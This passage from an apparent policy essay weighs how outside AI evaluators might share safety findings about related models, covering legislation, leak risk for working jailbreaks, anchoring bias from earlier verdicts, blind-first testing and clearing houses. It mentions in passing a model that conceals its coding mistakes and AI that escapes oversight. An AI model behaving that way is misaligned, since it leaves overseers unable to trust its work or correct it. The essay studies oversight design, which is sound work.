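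New guidance would be the quickest remedy. Courts might find it persuasive, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state authorities. Companies that ask the agencies about a particular plan often wait months for an answer.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would go further and protect exchanges about listed dangers, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure and AI that escapes oversight. Anyone who relied on the act in court would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost exclusively for security purposes. Recipients would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information.

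The bill is broad enough to cover evaluators as well as developers, but it would not release A from a confidentiality contract. It would cover a model that hides its coding mistakes only if the concealment substantially reduced people's ability to oversee the model or created another danger the bill lists.

The Schiff-Banks proposal's prospects are uncertain. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By early November the Senate had not begun to debate that bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Even the 2015 cybersecurity law on which the proposal was modelled expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

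Permission to share could also give a closed group of companies a greater advantage over outsiders. ProMarket criticises Project Glasswing, in which 40 powerful firms exchange technical data and get access to an advanced model, because members can secure their systems before outsiders can. An exchange of safety findings would raise the same objection if it excluded the small companies that fine-tune larger companies' models. Including them would help, but would also give more people access to dangerous details.

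### Misuse and loss of access

If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking a working attack before developers fixed the flaw, ten recipients would have an 18% chance of at least one leak, and 40 would have a 55% chance. A can reduce this risk by describing the weakness without sharing the attack, or by waiting for a fix. But waiting leaves the related model exposed, and developers cannot fix every copy of a model whose weights are public. A lack of private channels is also risky. Longpre and colleagues note that people already post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

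A developer that worries about what an evaluator will pass on may give it less time or fewer transcripts, or not invite it. METR and Redwood had a related worry when they wrote about the Hugging Face breach. If only one evaluator demanded a right to warn others, the developer could hire a more discreet one. If all evaluators required that right in their contracts, the developer would gain nothing by switching, but could still rely on its own staff. Evaluators who jointly refused to work without the right might also face a complaint under competition law, since enforcers can treat a joint refusal to deal as illegal.

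A law that required outside evaluation would remove most of the developer's bargaining power. But even if the law gave evaluators a right to see documents, engineers might not be willing to speak frankly to them.

### What a second evaluator adds

Sharing can also make the second evaluation less valuable. Suppose two related models have the same 100 flaws, and evaluators A and B each catch half of the flaws in the model they test. If they work independently, B catches half of the 50 flaws that A misses, so 25 escape both. If B only repeats A's checks, it finds the same 50 flaws as A, and the other 50 escape both.

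The 25% figure is based on what A and B know between them. If A and B never talk, B and its developer know of only 50 flaws in their own model and need A's findings to learn of another 25. So B gains from seeing A's findings, but the timing matters.

Suppose B has four days, each day of fresh searching catches about 16% of the remaining flaws, and checking A's whole list takes a day. The results would be as follows:

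| What B does | Flaws in its model that B misses |
|---|---|
| Searches for four days and never sees A's findings | 50 |
| Sees A's findings first and only repeats A's checks | 50 |
| Searches for three days, then checks A's findings | 30 |
| Searches for four days, then checks A's findings on an extra day | 25 |

If A's findings did not affect how B searches or interprets what it sees, B could do just as well by checking A's list on the first day and spending the other three days searching elsewhere. It might even do better, because it would know where A had already looked.

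Real evaluators are also less independent than this arithmetic assumes, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, a study of 240 pigmented skin growths, found that specialists' second opinions made diagnoses more reliable overall but did not substantially reduce misclassification. Two AI evaluators who use the same model to grade transcripts could likewise miss the same flaws, even if they never communicate.

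### How earlier verdicts influence experts

Forensic examiners are the best-studied group. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes an experiment in which researchers gave fingerprint examiners prints they had previously judged to match, and led them to believe that someone had earlier declared the match by mistake. The examiners were then likely to change their answer to "no match" or "cannot decide". The paper also cites a review that counted 29 studies showing the influence of confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines.

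*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes another experiment, in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. This is less direct evidence, because a confession is not a previous verdict on the prints. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* also reports that examiners sometimes change their minds without any biasing information, so bias may not explain the full 17%.

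A medical trial tested the effect of earlier verdicts more directly. Joann Elmore of the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues recruited dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), they randomly assigned each doctor a set of 18 biopsies to interpret in two phases. Physician's Weekly reports that 149 doctors made 5,322 interpretations, some with another doctor's diagnosis and some without, and that the researchers compared the two groups.

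The doctors tended to shift their diagnoses toward the earlier one, whether it was more severe or milder, even when they said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Most doctors wanted to see the earlier diagnosis, yet it swayed them from correct answers to incorrect ones, according to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022). If AI evaluators react the same way, hearing that a related model passed could mislead B as much as hearing that it failed.

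*Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, 2020) tested how knowing about a paper's earlier rejection affected 133 novice computer science reviewers. Those who knew that a similar conference had rejected a paper tended to underrate it, especially its quality. In 2002, the FDA feared a similar effect on ethics boards. The reviewers in the study were students and recent graduates, however, and experienced evaluators might resist the influence better.

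There appears to be no such experiment on AI evaluators. Software that counts correct answers leaves little room for bias, but an evaluator must still choose what to look for and decide whether an odd transcript shows deception or confusion. The forensic research suggests that ambiguity affects how much bias influences a decision, so these judgements may need the most protection from bias.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's model of a forensic examiner who declares a match once two samples are similar enough. If irrelevant information makes the examiner accept a lower degree of similarity, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. Thompson was replying to people who argue that additional context makes forensic decisions more accurate.

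That reply only partly applies to related AI models. A flaw in a parent model makes the same flaw more likely in its fine-tuned copy, whereas a suspect's confession does not make two fingerprints more alike. B should therefore take A's finding into account at some point. But if B interprets its own results in light of that finding, and B's developer then treats the two reports as separate evidence, the developer in effect counts A's evidence twice.

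### Testing blind first

In linear sequential unmasking, a remedy used in forensic science, an examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that rules limit later changes and that the examiner documents any that occur. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version in which experts start with the information that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them.

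A and B could adapt this procedure. A would put its finding in a sealed file, and B would plan its tests, run them and record a verdict before opening the file. B would then check for the flaw A found and write down anything it changed, with the reason. Under the expanded version, B would see A's test first, then A's results, and finally A's opinion of how serious the flaw was.

If A sent a file only after a failure, B could infer the failure from receiving the file, so A would have to send one for every related model, including those that passed. The method also does not work if A's finding is already public or B has too little time to test blind and then check the file.

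B needs some warnings before testing starts, for example that a shared test has an open internet connection. A colleague of B's who is not involved in the test could read the file immediately and interrupt B only for dangers of that kind.

Sealing a file also does not remove the biases that evaluators bring with them. *Biased and Biasing* distinguishes between sources of bias in a particular case and sources in the person handling it. Two evaluators who trained at the same organisation may look for problems in the same places, even if their employers carefully keep them apart.

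### Bilateral agreements or a clearing house

If ten evaluators each make a separate agreement with every other, they need 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2). They need only ten if each makes one agreement with a clearing house, a central body that passes findings to everyone they concern. For 20 evaluators, the figures are 190 and 20.

However, ten evaluators could sign one joint agreement, as the nuclear regulators did, without setting up a clearing house. The better reason for a clearing house is that it could match findings to related models. Even if A did not know that B existed, a clearing house that knew what both were testing could see that A's finding mattered to B.

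If a clearing house kept every finding, an attacker could steal them all from one place. Nobody would get a warning while its staff were away for a weekend or waiting for a developer's approval, so evaluators would still need each other's phone numbers for emergencies.

Direct sharing has security problems too. If all ten evaluators sent every finding to one another, an attacker would have ten places to steal the full collection from. A clearing house could instead hold only an index of models and types of flaw, and let evaluators exchange the evidence directly. FLARE-AI already does not keep central copies of reports by default. An index would contain far fewer dangerous details, though it could still reveal that an unreleased model exists.

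Both arrangements still require the developers' consent. If each of the ten evaluators worked for six developers, they would have to amend up to 60 confidentiality contracts, more than the 45 agreements they would need with one another.

### Choices that remain

The designers of an exchange must choose whether evaluators share verdicts or evidence. Verdicts reveal few secrets but can mislead, as with the European device refusals. Transcripts are more informative but more sensitive, and they give B more material that could bias it. An exchange could start with a verdict and a short reason, and release the evidence only to evaluators who have a related model and have finished testing it blind.

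Sending a warning before a flaw is repaired gives attackers a chance to use the flaw if the warning leaks, but a warning sent after the repair may arrive when the related model is already on sale. Waiting makes sense for a working attack, but for a flaw such as concealed coding mistakes, it mostly protects the first developer's reputation.

Another choice is whether to require evaluators to share findings or only permit them to. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to share if it is only permitted to, whereas one that is required to share can tell the developer it had no choice. But a requirement may also lead evaluators to report every doubt for fear of punishment, and lead developers to avoid outside evaluation where they can.

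A draft federal bill proposed by Anthropic would require registered evaluators to report certain kinds of imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If B had only four days with a related model, a report filed at the 72-hour deadline would leave B one day to act, even if the department passed the warning on immediately. Baker Botts does not mention any requirement for the department to do so.

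Finally, someone has to decide which models are related. Evaluators can often only guess, and developers have reasons to hide their models' ancestry. A regulator or clearing house could ask developers to confidentially register each model's starting weights, teacher model, training data and training methods.

Such a register would connect a model to its fine-tuned copies and the models distilled from it, as long as their developers knew the ancestry and reported it honestly. It would be less reliable at connecting models that share a faulty training method, because two companies can develop the same method independently and describe it in different words. An expert would then have to read the finding about one company's model and recognise that the other's might have the same problem.
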